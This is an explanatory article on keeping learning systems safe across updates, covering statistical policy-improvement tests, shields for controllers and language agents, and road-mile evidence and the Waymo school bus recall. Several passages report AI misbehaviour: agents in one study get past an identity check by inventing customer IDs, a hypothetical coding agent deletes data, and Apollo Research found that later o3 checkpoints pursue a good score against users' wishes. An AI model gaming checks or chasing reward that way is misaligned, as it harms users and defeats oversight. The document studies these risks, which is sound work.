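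Keeping the old policy is still a standard option. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies it to systems that write N answers and pick the one with the highest score. The system switches from one answer to several only if a lower bound on the improvement is positive.

### When the environment drifts as well

Thomas and colleagues assume the environment stays the same, but a patient's response to insulin changes over time, so the right dose may be different a few months later.

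*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) introduces SPIN, a method that forecasts how well a candidate policy will perform. SPIN uses importance sampling to estimate how well the candidate would have done in each past run, then fits a smooth curve to these estimates and extends it over the next few runs. To measure the forecast's uncertainty, it randomly flips the signs of the errors around the curve, fits a new curve to the altered data, and repeats this hundreds of times. It forecasts the baseline's performance the same way. The candidate replaces the baseline only if the lower bound of its forecast is above the upper bound of the baseline's. Each bound is allowed to be wrong 2.5% of the time, so the target for bad replacements is 5%.

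Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN in two simulated domains: a recommender system whose users' interests change with the seasons, and a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. In the diabetes simulator, each run covered one day, and the policy set the patient's insulin dose before meals. They made the patient's body drift back and forth between two known configurations, and started from a dosing rule close to the best one for the first day, like one a doctor might have prescribed. For comparison, they ran a method like that of Thomas and colleagues, which assumes a stationary environment. They averaged the results over 1,000 settings of each method instead of reporting the best one.

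In the recommender system, the methods used a policy worse than the baseline this often:

| Method | No drift | Slow drift | Medium drift | Fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test that assumes no drift | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that assumed no drift exceeded its 5% target by a factor of two to four, and it did worst when the drift was slow. Fast drift makes past scores vary so much that the test rarely reaches the confidence level required to change anything. With slow drift, the scores vary less, so the test can reach that level even when the change is a mistake. A developer who ignores drift because it seems slow may therefore be taking a larger risk than one who ignores fast drift.

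SPIN came much closer to the target but still missed it at the two higher speeds. In the diabetes simulator, SPIN's failure rate also stayed near 5%, while the stationary method again failed far more often. Both methods improved treatment by similar amounts on average, because the stationary method's worse policies offset the gains from its better ones.

SPIN works only if performance changes smoothly and the agent's own actions do not cause the drift. Chandak and colleagues say that physical damage to a robot, a sensor upgrade or a completely new task would violate the smoothness condition.

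### Twenty updates instead of one

With a 5% error rate per update, the risk of accepting a worse version grows with the number of updates, and a company that ships a new version every two weeks runs about 26 tests a year. If 20 candidates are all worse than the versions they would replace, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. This is a worst case, since a better candidate cannot be a bad replacement. If only ten of the 20 are worse, the chance is about 40%.

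The original paper by Thomas and colleagues wrongly put the chance of at least one bad policy over any number of updates at no more than 2δ, or 10% in their experiments. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the limit to kδ for k updates. For 20 updates at δ = 5%, that limit is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Thomas added that nobody had yet shown whether the lower figure for independent tests, 64% in this case, applies to the method, because its tests share training data and are not independent.

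The obvious remedy is to divide the permitted error among the tests. With 20 tests at 0.25% each, the total stays within 5%. If nobody knows how many updates will follow, the developer can give each test a smaller share than the last, so that the shares never add up to more than the total permitted error. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) halves the share every round. For AI systems that modify themselves, *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) suggests a schedule that shrinks more slowly, in which the k-th test gets δ/[k(k + 1)], where δ is the total permitted error. If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5% and the twentieth gets 0.012%.

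Stricter tests also reject more good updates. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, a test at the 5% level detected a modest real improvement 29% of the time. At the stricter level allotted to the tenth test, it detected the improvement less than 5% of the time.

Their other results are mixed. In one task, a program repeatedly changed its own settings for numerical integration. When a quick check on eight examples was enough to adopt a change, 76.5% of the histories contained at least one change that did not help. A proper test before each change reduced this to zero but took about nine times as many comparisons. But a constant 5% level did just as well there as the shrinking one. In a set of artificial histories, the shrinking levels reduced the share with any useless or harmful change from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the errors they prevented were changes with no effect,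 and the systems ended up performing worse because they missed useful updates.

### A risk budget for a whole schedule

With all these methods, the developer decides on one candidate at a time. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, plan the whole sequence of updates in advance. The developer trains a new candidate in every period but decides at the start in which periods to release one. The plan must keep the expected number of updates that make things worse within a set budget. A budget of 0.05 also limits the chance of one or more such updates to at most 5%, because that chance cannot exceed the expected number.

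The method needs records of many earlier training histories. For every pair of periods, it calculates how much value the earlier candidate would provide if it stayed in use until the later period, and the share of histories in which the later candidate was worse. A schedule is a sequence of periods, such as 1, 12, 30 and 60. Each jump from one period in the schedule to the next adds some value and uses some of the risk budget. The risks add up even if they are not independent, and dynamic programming, a standard algorithm, finds the most valuable schedule that the budget allows.

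Waiting longer between policy replacements makes each one safer, because expected improvement grows faster than random variation. If candidates improve by an average of m per period with standard deviation s, the expected gain after h periods is m × h, while the standard deviation is only s times the square root of h. Suppose m/s is 0.3. A candidate one period newer than the deployed policy has a 38% probability of being worse. This falls to 17% after 10 periods and 5% after 30. If m/s is only 0.1, reaching 5% takes about 270 periods, nine times as long. More frequent updates are therefore justified when gains are more reliable.

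A stricter budget lengthens the best waiting time only modestly. Zhou and colleagues show that this time grows roughly with the logarithm of T/ε, where T is the number of periods and ε is the budget. For 60 periods, cutting the budget from 0.1 to 0.01 lengthens the wait by about a third.

In a simulation with reliable gains and a budget of 0.01, the paper's schedule achieved 82% of the benefit of updating in every period, while the best schedule with equal intervals achieved 53%. A second test used data from the International Stroke Trial, a randomised trial of aspirin and heparin with about 19,000 patients. The policy determined who should get aspirin, with the aim that patients would be alive and independent after six months. Updating at all 45 opportunities would have produced about 22.5 bad updates, so each update was about as likely to be bad as not. TheSmallest budget at which the schedule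 made any update was 0.43, so a hospital that insisted on a budget of 0.05 would have kept its first policy.

These numbers are somewhat optimistic, because Zhou and colleagues used the same estimates to choose the schedules and to score them. Their method also assumes that the deployed policy does not influence the data used to train later candidates, which rules out continual learning.

### Rare disasters can disappear in an average

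Most of these methods define a bad update as one that lowers average performance, but an update can raise the average and still make the policy much more dangerous. Some approval rules also let each version be slightly worse than the last, and these small losses can add up.

Suppose a coding agent scores 0.80 on average and never deletes a customer's database. A new version scores 0.82 on ordinary tasks but deletes a database once in 10,000 tasks, scoring 0 on that task. Its average is 0.8199, so with enough data it passes the test. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their budget limits how often updates do harm but not how much harm they do, and Wu and colleagues say that their guarantee does not cover catastrophic losses.

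Chittepu and colleagues test harm directly, but this helps only partly because they still test the average. If 99 answers each have a harm score of −1 and one has a score of +50, the average is −0.49, which is below their usual threshold of 0.

The developer could give a deletion a lower score, say −10,000 points. The new version's true average would then be about −0.18, well below the baseline's. But a test of 3,000 runs has a 74% chance of containing no deletions, and in that case a developer using a t-test or bootstrap would conclude that the new version is an improvement. A test based on a concentration inequality accounts for the whole range of possible scores, but with a range of 10,000 points it would reject practically every candidate, good or bad.

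That leaves testing the failure probability itself, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs of each new version.

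## Shields: a safety guarantee that does not depend on the policy

Running every new version 30,000 times is often impractical, especially for a developer who releases one every two weeks. One alternative is a shield, a component that checks each action the agent proposes against a model of the system and replaces any action that could lead to a forbidden state. As long as the model is right, the agent stays out of those states however much its policy changes.

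### How a shield works

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from rules that the agent must never break and a rough model of what the environment can do. One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The agent controls the inflow valve and tries to save energy. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds after each switch.

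If the valve opens at 94 litres and nothing flows out, the tank can reach 100 litres before the valve is allowed to close again. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because at 3 litres a three-second closure could empty it.

To find such limits automatically, an algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment. It looks for all the states from which the agent can keep to the rules forever, whatever the environment does within the model. Call these the safe states. The guarantee then takes three steps:

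1. The run starts in a safe state.
2. Every safe state offers at least one action that leads only to safe states, whatever the environment does.
3. The shield lets only such actions through, so the next state is safe too, and the same argument applies again.

None of these steps uses the policy. No run can break the rules, so the failure probability is zero for every policy, including one that differs from the tested policy in every decision.

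A shield's safety guarantee does not depend on the agent's policy. It requires only that a safe continuation exists, because the shield can force the agent to take it. A safety critic can't provide this guarantee because it predicts what happens if the current policy goes on acting.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in grid mazes, a water tank, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. But a policy that trains with a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield corrects them every time. The shield therefore has to stay on after training, and a failure rate measured with the shield on does not apply to the policy alone.

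### Shields that allow some risk

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a guarantee of no failures is often too conservative. If every action carries a tiny risk, a shield with this guarantee would have to block them all.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent a risk budget for the whole run. Suppose the budget is 10%, and the agent takes an action with a 9% chance of immediate failure. If it survives, it has only about 1.1% left for the rest of the run, because 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011 is about 0.10. The shield then blocks a second such action, whereas SQRL's fixed threshold for each action would allow it. Every policy that obeys the shield has a failure probability of at most 10%, so this upper bound still holds after retraining.

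The bound depends on how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and developers usually have to estimate those probabilities from data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a range for each probability and assume the worst value in it. In their simulated tasks, these shields met the required safety level. Shields built on single best estimates often missed it when data were scarce, although they often earned good rewards. With scarce data, the agent earns less under the range-based shields, and in one Pacman task the ranges were at first too wide to build a shield.

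### What the guarantee assumes

A shield prevents only the harms in its rules. In Seaquest, the rules made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. They did not cover collisions with enemies, so a perfectly shielded submarine could still sink. Similarly, a shield that only keeps a car from hitting obstacles may brake so hard that the car behind runs into it.

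The shield also needs correct information about the system's state. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) studies systems such as a taxiing aircraft that uses a camera to follow the runway's centre line. If a neural network misreads the image, the shield may approve an action that is safe in the estimated state but unsafe in the actual one.

A policy change can also make these misreadings more common. Suppose a car's camera misjudges distances in 0.1% of images on straight roads and 5% in bends. If the old policy spends 2% of its time in bends, the overall error rate is about 0.2%. If the new policy takes more winding roads and spends 40% of its time in bends, the rate rises to about 2.1%, although the camera is the same. A shield that relied on the overall rate would no longer have a valid guarantee. Scarbro and Mangal avoid this by estimating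 the error rate separately for each true state, since those rates do not depend on how often the policy visits each state. Fog or a dirty lens can still change these rates. The method uses ranges to leave some margin for this, but the version with a full guarantee was too slow for their largest test problems.

The last assumption concerns the system's dynamics, meaning how it responds to each action. For a vehicle, this includes how quickly it can stop.

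### A shield with outdated brakes

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, use a shield that keeps a simulated vehicle far enough from every obstacle to brake in time. A vehicle with mass m and maximum braking force F slows down at a rate of F/m. At speed v towards an obstacle, it therefore needs a distance of

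m × v² / (2F)

to stop. The shield overrides any action that would leave it with less.

Suppose the shield assumes a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2 (in the simulation's units), and the vehicle drives straight at an obstacle at speed 2. The formula gives 1 × 4 / 4 = 1, so the shield lets the vehicle keep that speed until the obstacle is 1 unit away. If the brakes have worn down to a force of 1, the vehicle needs 2 units to stop. Full braking over the 1 unit available reduces v² from 4 to 2, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at a speed of about 1.4.

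| Actual braking force | Actual mass | Distance needed to stop | Result with the old shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | Stops just in time |
| 1.8 | 1 | 1.11 | Hits at speed 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | Hits at speed 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.60 | Hits at speed 1.22 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | Stops 0.33 units short |

Even with a 10% loss of braking force, the vehicle still has almost a third of its initial speed at impact, because a braking vehicle loses most of its speed in the last stretch before it stops. In the bottom row, the old shield is safe but needlessly strict.

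An outdated shield also makes safety depend on the policy again. With worn brakes, a policy that has learned to drive right up to the shield's limit would hit the obstacle, while one that always brakes early would not.

### The four scenarios

In the experiment, the vehicle had to reach a goal among ten round obstacles, with new random positions in every episode. A neural network chose the force and the rate of turning. Stolz and colleagues trained five versions of this controller with the shield on, for two million steps each, at a mass of 1 and maximum braking and accelerating forces of 2. They then varied the two forces between 0.5 and 3.5 and the mass between 0.4 and 1.6. At each setting they ran every controller for 100 episodes in four scenarios:

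1. **Old shield, old controller.** The vehicle had collisions, mostly when the braking force was low or the mass was high, as the formula predicts.
2. **Repaired shield, old controller.** With the correct mass and forces in the shield, the collisions disappeared at every setting. At low braking forces, the shield kept larger distances and intervened more often. At high braking forces, it gave the vehicle more freedom, and the vehicle reached the goal more often. A higher accelerating force slightly reduced performance.
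3. **Repaired shield, fine-tuned controller.** A further 200,000 training steps improved the reward and the share of episodes that reached the goal when the accelerating force was high. Elsewhere they made little difference.
4. **Repaired shield, retrained controller.** Two million steps from scratch had much the same effect as fine-tuning.

Repairing the shield stopped the collisions without any new training. Five controllers with 100 episodes each give 500 collision-free runs per setting, which alone support an upper bound of only about 0.6% on the average collision rate, by the rule of three. Any stronger safety claim depends on the braking formula, which fits this vehicle unusually well: the simulation has no noise, the obstacles stand still, and the repaired shield has exactly the right mass and forces. Stolz and colleagues suspect that the task was too simple to show much benefit from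 retraining, and expect larger effects in harder tasks.

### Deciding what to update

The experiment follows two consistency rules, which determine what needs updating after a change.

The first rule, safety consistency, is mandatory. The shield's values for mass, braking force and accelerating force must match those in every other engineering model of the vehicle. If a design change makes the vehicle heavier, software copies the new mass into the shield and recalculates the shield's limits. It doesn't copy values from the shield back to the other models, because editing the shield doesn't change the vehicle.

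The second rule, behavioural consistency, concerns performance. A neural network's weights do not show whether it still suits the vehicle, so the developer sets minimum scores for the shielded controller. If the controller falls short, the developer fine-tunes it, retrains it or designs a new one. In the experiment, Stolz and colleagues set no minimum scores and applied the repairs after every change to find out which measurements would be useful. The share of steps in which the shield intervened was a poor warning sign, because it also rose in some settings where the vehicle did as well as before or better. The median reward was more informative, but they recommend combining it with measures such as how often the vehicle reaches the goal.

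With a valid shield, a new version of the controller therefore needs a new performance test but no new proof of safety. New tyres, a heavier load or a different camera is now what should trigger a safety reassessment. This is a real saving if the software changes every two weeks and the brakes once a year. (A real car would still need evidence from the road, because other drivers do not follow a formula.)

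But the repair works only if someone notices the change. The experiment's repair rule read the new mass and braking force directly from the simulator, whereas real brakes wear down gradually and no design document records the wear. A developer could instead build the shield for the worst values they expect. For a mass of 1.6 and a braking force of 1, the vehicle would then have to keep a distance of 3.2 at speed 2, more than three times as much as before, and it might never get through a narrow gap.

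A shield can instead measure unknown properties of the system during use. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield for trains that starts with cautious assumptions about braking and relaxes them as measurements come in. The shielded agents never crashed, and switching off the measurements worsened performance in all four case studies. However, the proof assumes that the unknown braking parameters stay constant while the shield estimates them, so it would not cover brakes that wear out during the trip. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that infers hidden properties such as friction during use, but it proves only a bound on the average rate of cost, which is weaker than a guarantee of no crashes.

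### Why language tasks are harder

Shields also work for language agents when the rules concern specific commands, so that the developer can write down exactly what the agent must not do. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that, on several benchmarks, its system followed every rule about the order of actions.

Most instructions for office work are less exact. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns written manuals into shields. In its example, an agent booking business trips must check the distance first, avoid flights under 500 km, and choose business class only if the trip is urgent and economy is full. A language model translates the manual into logical formulas. The shield then blocks any booking tool call that would violate them and suggests a permitted next step. On a set of airline tasks, GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, passed the compliance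 check in all five attempts on 61% of tasks with the shield, up from 34% without it.

That is a large improvement, but it is far from a guarantee. The translation may be wrong, especially where the manual is ambiguous. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark where only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. MENTOR also needs a language model to interpret requests and some of the tools' replies. If the model wrongly labels a trip as urgent, the shield approves the wrong ticket, just as a car's shield fails when the camera measures a distance wrongly.

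An agent can also comply with a rule while defeating its purpose. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a study of two small models on airline and retail tasks, a safety check stopped up to 94% of the forbidden actions. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely, and they often got past the identity check by making up a customer's ID. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that the value of such checks depends as much on what the agent's log records as on which rules the formal language can express. For example, a rule against invented IDs cannot work if the log does not record where each ID came from.

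Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found no system that formally guarantees a language agent's safety over its whole task. A car's forbidden state is contact with an obstacle, and a short formula can be used to avoid it. The harm from a chatbot's advice depends on who reads it and what they do next, which nobody can reliably model. MENTOR does not check what the agent writes to people.

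A shield can guarantee only part of a coding agent's safety. It can block a command that deletes a customer's database, and the block holds however the agent's policy changes. But the agent could also write a maintenance script that deletes the same data when an engineer runs it a month later. To stop that, the shield would have to predict what the script will do on a system it has no model of.

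## Self-driving cars: counting road miles across software releases

A shield can keep a car far enough from an obstacle to brake in time, but no formula can predict what every other driver, cyclist and pedestrian will do. A company that wants to show that its self-driving cars rarely kill anyone therefore has to drive them on real roads and count the deaths. Deaths are so rare that this takes years, and the company keeps replacing the software in the meantime.

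### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about p = 0.0000000109 per mile. The calculation uses the rule of three, with miles in place of runs. After n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 3/n. For that bound to be as low as p, n has to be about 3/0.0000000109, or 275 million miles.

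A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, and that is the best case because it assumes no deaths. Measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths.

Fleets have grown since then. In October 2025 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, said that cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, were driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, driving 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years. But NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists Waymo software releases on 20 August and 5 November 2025, eleven weeks apart.

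### Old miles, new software

Suppose a company drives 137.5 million miles with version A of its software, then another 137.5 million with version B, and nobody dies. The company now has its 275 million fatality-free miles, but it drove half of them with software it no longer uses.

One extreme is to discard the half of the miles driven by the old version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the underlying principle that testing supports a reliability claim only if the software tested is the same version the claim is about. Version B's miles support an upper bound of about 2.2 deaths per 100 million miles, twice the human rate, and the count restarts at zero with the next release. A release that lasts eleven weeks at two million miles a week collects 22 million miles, enough for a bound of about 14 deaths per 100 million. At that pace the company could never show that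 any version is as safe as a human driver.

The other extreme is to pool the miles from all versions. The 275 million clean miles then support a death rate no higher than the human one, but only for the average of the two versions, weighted by miles. If version A were perfect, version B could still be twice as deadly as a human driver, a bound no better than the one from B's miles alone. The pooled total shows even less about a new version.

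| Version B's share of the 275 million clean miles | Upper bound on B's deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.09 |
| 50% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 1% | 109 |

Pooling is therefore justified only if we have another reason to think B is no worse than A. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) describe one possible reason in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. A simple safety system that does not learn, such as one that stops the car, may catch nearly all the mistakes of the learned driving software. The overall failure rate could then stay about the same as the software changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a new version makes different mistakes, and the safety system may be worse at catching them.

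Measuring how much the update changed the driving does not help much either. If the software makes ten decisions a second, it makes 1,440 decisions per mile at 25 miles per hour. The T × e bound from the first section would then stay below the human death rate only if the two versions differed in fewer than about one decision in 130 billion.

### Carrying over part of the evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise between the two extremes. Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed it for systems where failures are rare and serious, such as nuclear plant protection systems.

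Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate before testing, and updates it with the test results. When a test ends without failures, the updated estimate depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a complete one. In the conservative method, the assessor makes only a few statements that they can defend. Many priors fit those statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the car's safety.

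In Zhao and colleagues' example, the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that version A is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Evidence about its safety systems might justify this confidence. Version A must then drive 69 million miles without a fatality, instead of 275 million, for the assessor to be 95% confident that it is no deadlier than a human driver. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, it must drive 476 million.

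After 69 million clean miles, the company replaces A with B. The assessor is 99% confident that B is no worse than A. The least favourable prior that fits both statements divides the probability among three cases:

- **89%:** both versions are 100 times safer than human drivers.
- **10%:** both are very slightly deadlier than human drivers.
- **1%:** A almost never kills anyone, and B is very slightly deadlier than human drivers.

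A car with the human death rate has only a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so A's clean record is evidence against the second case, though not against the third, where A would have had a clean record anyway. The first case's probability falls only from 0.89 to 0.883, because even a very safe car has a small chance of a death. Confidence in B is therefore 0.883/(0.883 + 0.047 + 0.010), or about 94%, before B has driven a mile. It rises to 95% if B then drives 19 million miles without a death.

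The same formula gives very different results when the assessor is less sure about the update:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Confidence that B is as safe as human drivers, before it drives | Clean miles B needs to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0 |
| 99% | 94% | 19 million |
| 95% | 90% | 72 million |
| 80% | 74% | 177 million |

(Zhao and colleagues round the last figure to 170 million.)

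If the assessor is 80% confident that B is no worse than A, B needs far more miles than A did, even though the assessor now has more evidence. This is because the assessor began with a strong belief about A's safety but has said only that B is probably no worse. An assessor with equally strong direct evidence about B would do better to assess B from scratch.

More miles with version A cannot remove the doubt about the update. With 80% confidence in the update, no driving record for A, however long and clean, raises confidence in B above 78%. A very long record even lowers confidence in B, because it makes the third case, an almost perfect A followed by a worse B, more plausible.

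So the risk estimate depends almost entirely on the assessor's confidence that the update did no harm, and 99% confidence is hard to justify. By the rule of three, an assessor who relied only on the company's past updates would need about 300 of them, none of which had made the car deadlier. At one release every eleven weeks, that would take more than 60 years. In practice, the assessor has to base the confidence level on simulation, testing and engineering judgement, and the formula can't correct it if it is too optimistic.

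Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the "all-or-nothing" treatment of old evidence and apply the method to a change of season. Their assessor also has a direct belief about safety in the new conditions. In their example, 1,000 clean driving scenarios in winter count as about 120 in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, partly because the share of hazardous scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. They leave software updates to future work. An update is harder to judge this way because the car can respond differently to the same scenarios.

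A more modest aim is to show that the next stage of deployment is unlikely to end in an accident. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini take this approach in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety from Past Safe Operation* (2022), where each accident-free stage helps to justify a larger one.

### Waymo's pooled record

Waymo's latest figures cover more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Compared with human drivers, its cars were in 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury. Waymo gave more detail for the 220.6 million miles up to March 2026:

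| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% | 83% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% | 77% to 86% |

Waymo draws 95% confidence intervals on its graphs. The intervals in the table come from a Poisson calculation that uses the crash counts implied by the published figures and assumes the human rates are known exactly. The first interval is wide because the 94% figure is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50.

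The comparison group is people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas, on the kinds of roads that Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

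These differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But the figures pool the miles of every release and are broken down by city and crash type, not by software version. Pooling works for judging whether Waymo's cars have made these cities safer so far. Anyone who uses the figures to predict the next release also has to assume that it will drive about as well as the average of the earlier ones.

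A bad release could easily go unnoticed in the pooled total. Suppose one release drove 22 million of the 220.6 million miles and was as dangerous as the average human driver. It would have had about five serious-injury crashes, compared with 0.3 for an average Waymo release over the same distance. The pooled record would still show about 85% fewer of these crashes than human drivers have. Crashes with any injury allow a better check because they are more common. An average release of that size would have about 16, so a doubling would probably be noticeable.

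The total of 270 million miles is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it does not meet the conditions of their test. The test requires a car with a constant death rate to drive that distance without a death, whereas Waymo's figures combine miles from many software releases and count deaths together with serious injuries.

### The school bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses but then drove on too early.

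According to the recall report Waymo filed with NHTSA, this resulted from an interaction between old and new software. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the school bus, so the car moved off while the stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this problem before, and a test of the new prediction method alone might not have revealed it.

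Most cars received the release in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October its engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which cars passed stopped school buses. NHTSA opened its own investigation that month after a media report about a car in Atlanta, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. On 30 October Waymo decided to fix the fault outside its normal release schedule, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall followed in December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

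There were no collisions, so even a separate crash count for the August release would have missed the fault. Waymo found it by counting a more frequent event that can lead to a crash. Counting such events is one of the few practical ways to notice a dangerous update before anyone gets hurt, but it works only for events the company thinks to count.

The fix did not end the problem. The Austin school district reported 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about the software. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but by mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe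 into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

Both statements can be true, and neither gives the rate of violations. The repair was finished about nine weeks after the wide rollout of the August release, and the new inquiry came almost a year after that. If Waymo's cars had passed ten stopped buses in those nine weeks and 15 in the next 50, most incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by almost three quarters. Schools were closed for part of the later period, but the fleet drove more miles each week. To judge the fix, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped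 school buses each version encountered and how many it passed.

At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, describes a violation in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Fixing the feature behind the recall would not have prevented this, so a failure probability for Waymo's service has to include errors by remote staff as well as by the driving software.

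### What UN Regulation 156 requires before a release

Waymo did not need federal approval before installing the August release. US regulators mostly act after a defect appears, through investigations and recalls. In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, including Japan and the European Union's members but not the United States, manufacturers have duties to meet before they release an update.

These countries use type approval, in which an authority checks a model of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. Regulation 156, in force since 2021, extends this to software. The manufacturer needs a certified system for managing updates, and the certificate lasts at most three years. Before each release, the manufacturer has to:

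- identify which vehicles will receive the update and confirm that it is compatible with them
- identify how the updated system interacts with other systems in the vehicle
- assess whether the update affects any approved system, changes any function that the law covers, or affects anything else the vehicle needs for safe driving
- confirm that the update has passed the manufacturer's own verification and validation, and record this for the authorities

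If an update affects what the authority approved, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which decides whether the approval needs an extension or new tests. Otherwise the manufacturer can release the update without a new approval. (Medical device regulators also allow some updates without a new review, if they have approved the plan for them in advance.) For updates sent over the air, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state if the installation fails.

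The regulation also introduces an identification number for the software relevant to each approval. The number must change when an update leads to an extended or new approval, but not at every release, so two versions that drive slightly differently can share a number. The manufacturer must still keep a register of the software each number covers.

Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to look for side effects before the release. It sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of test miles, and it does not specify how much of the old version's record still counts. Under such a rule, Waymo would probably have had to examine how its new prediction method interacted with the older feature for buses, but it would have found the fault only if someone had tested the two together at a stopped school bus.

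## Reward-seeking measured at several stages of one training run

The Waymo release of August 2025 made some cars drive past stopped school buses, an unintended change. Training can have similar side effects on a language model. They are easier to study in a model than in cars on the road, because the developer saves checkpoints during training and can give each one the same test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to test four checkpoints of OpenAI's model o3 in this way. The later checkpoints were much more likely to do what they predicted would earn a good score, even against the wishes of the people they were meant to serve.

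### Pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning on a language model repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. A grader, usually an automatic program, scores every answer. For a coding task it may run a set of tests and give 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
3. An update changes the weights so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.
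4. The updated model answers the next batch.

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its o-series models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

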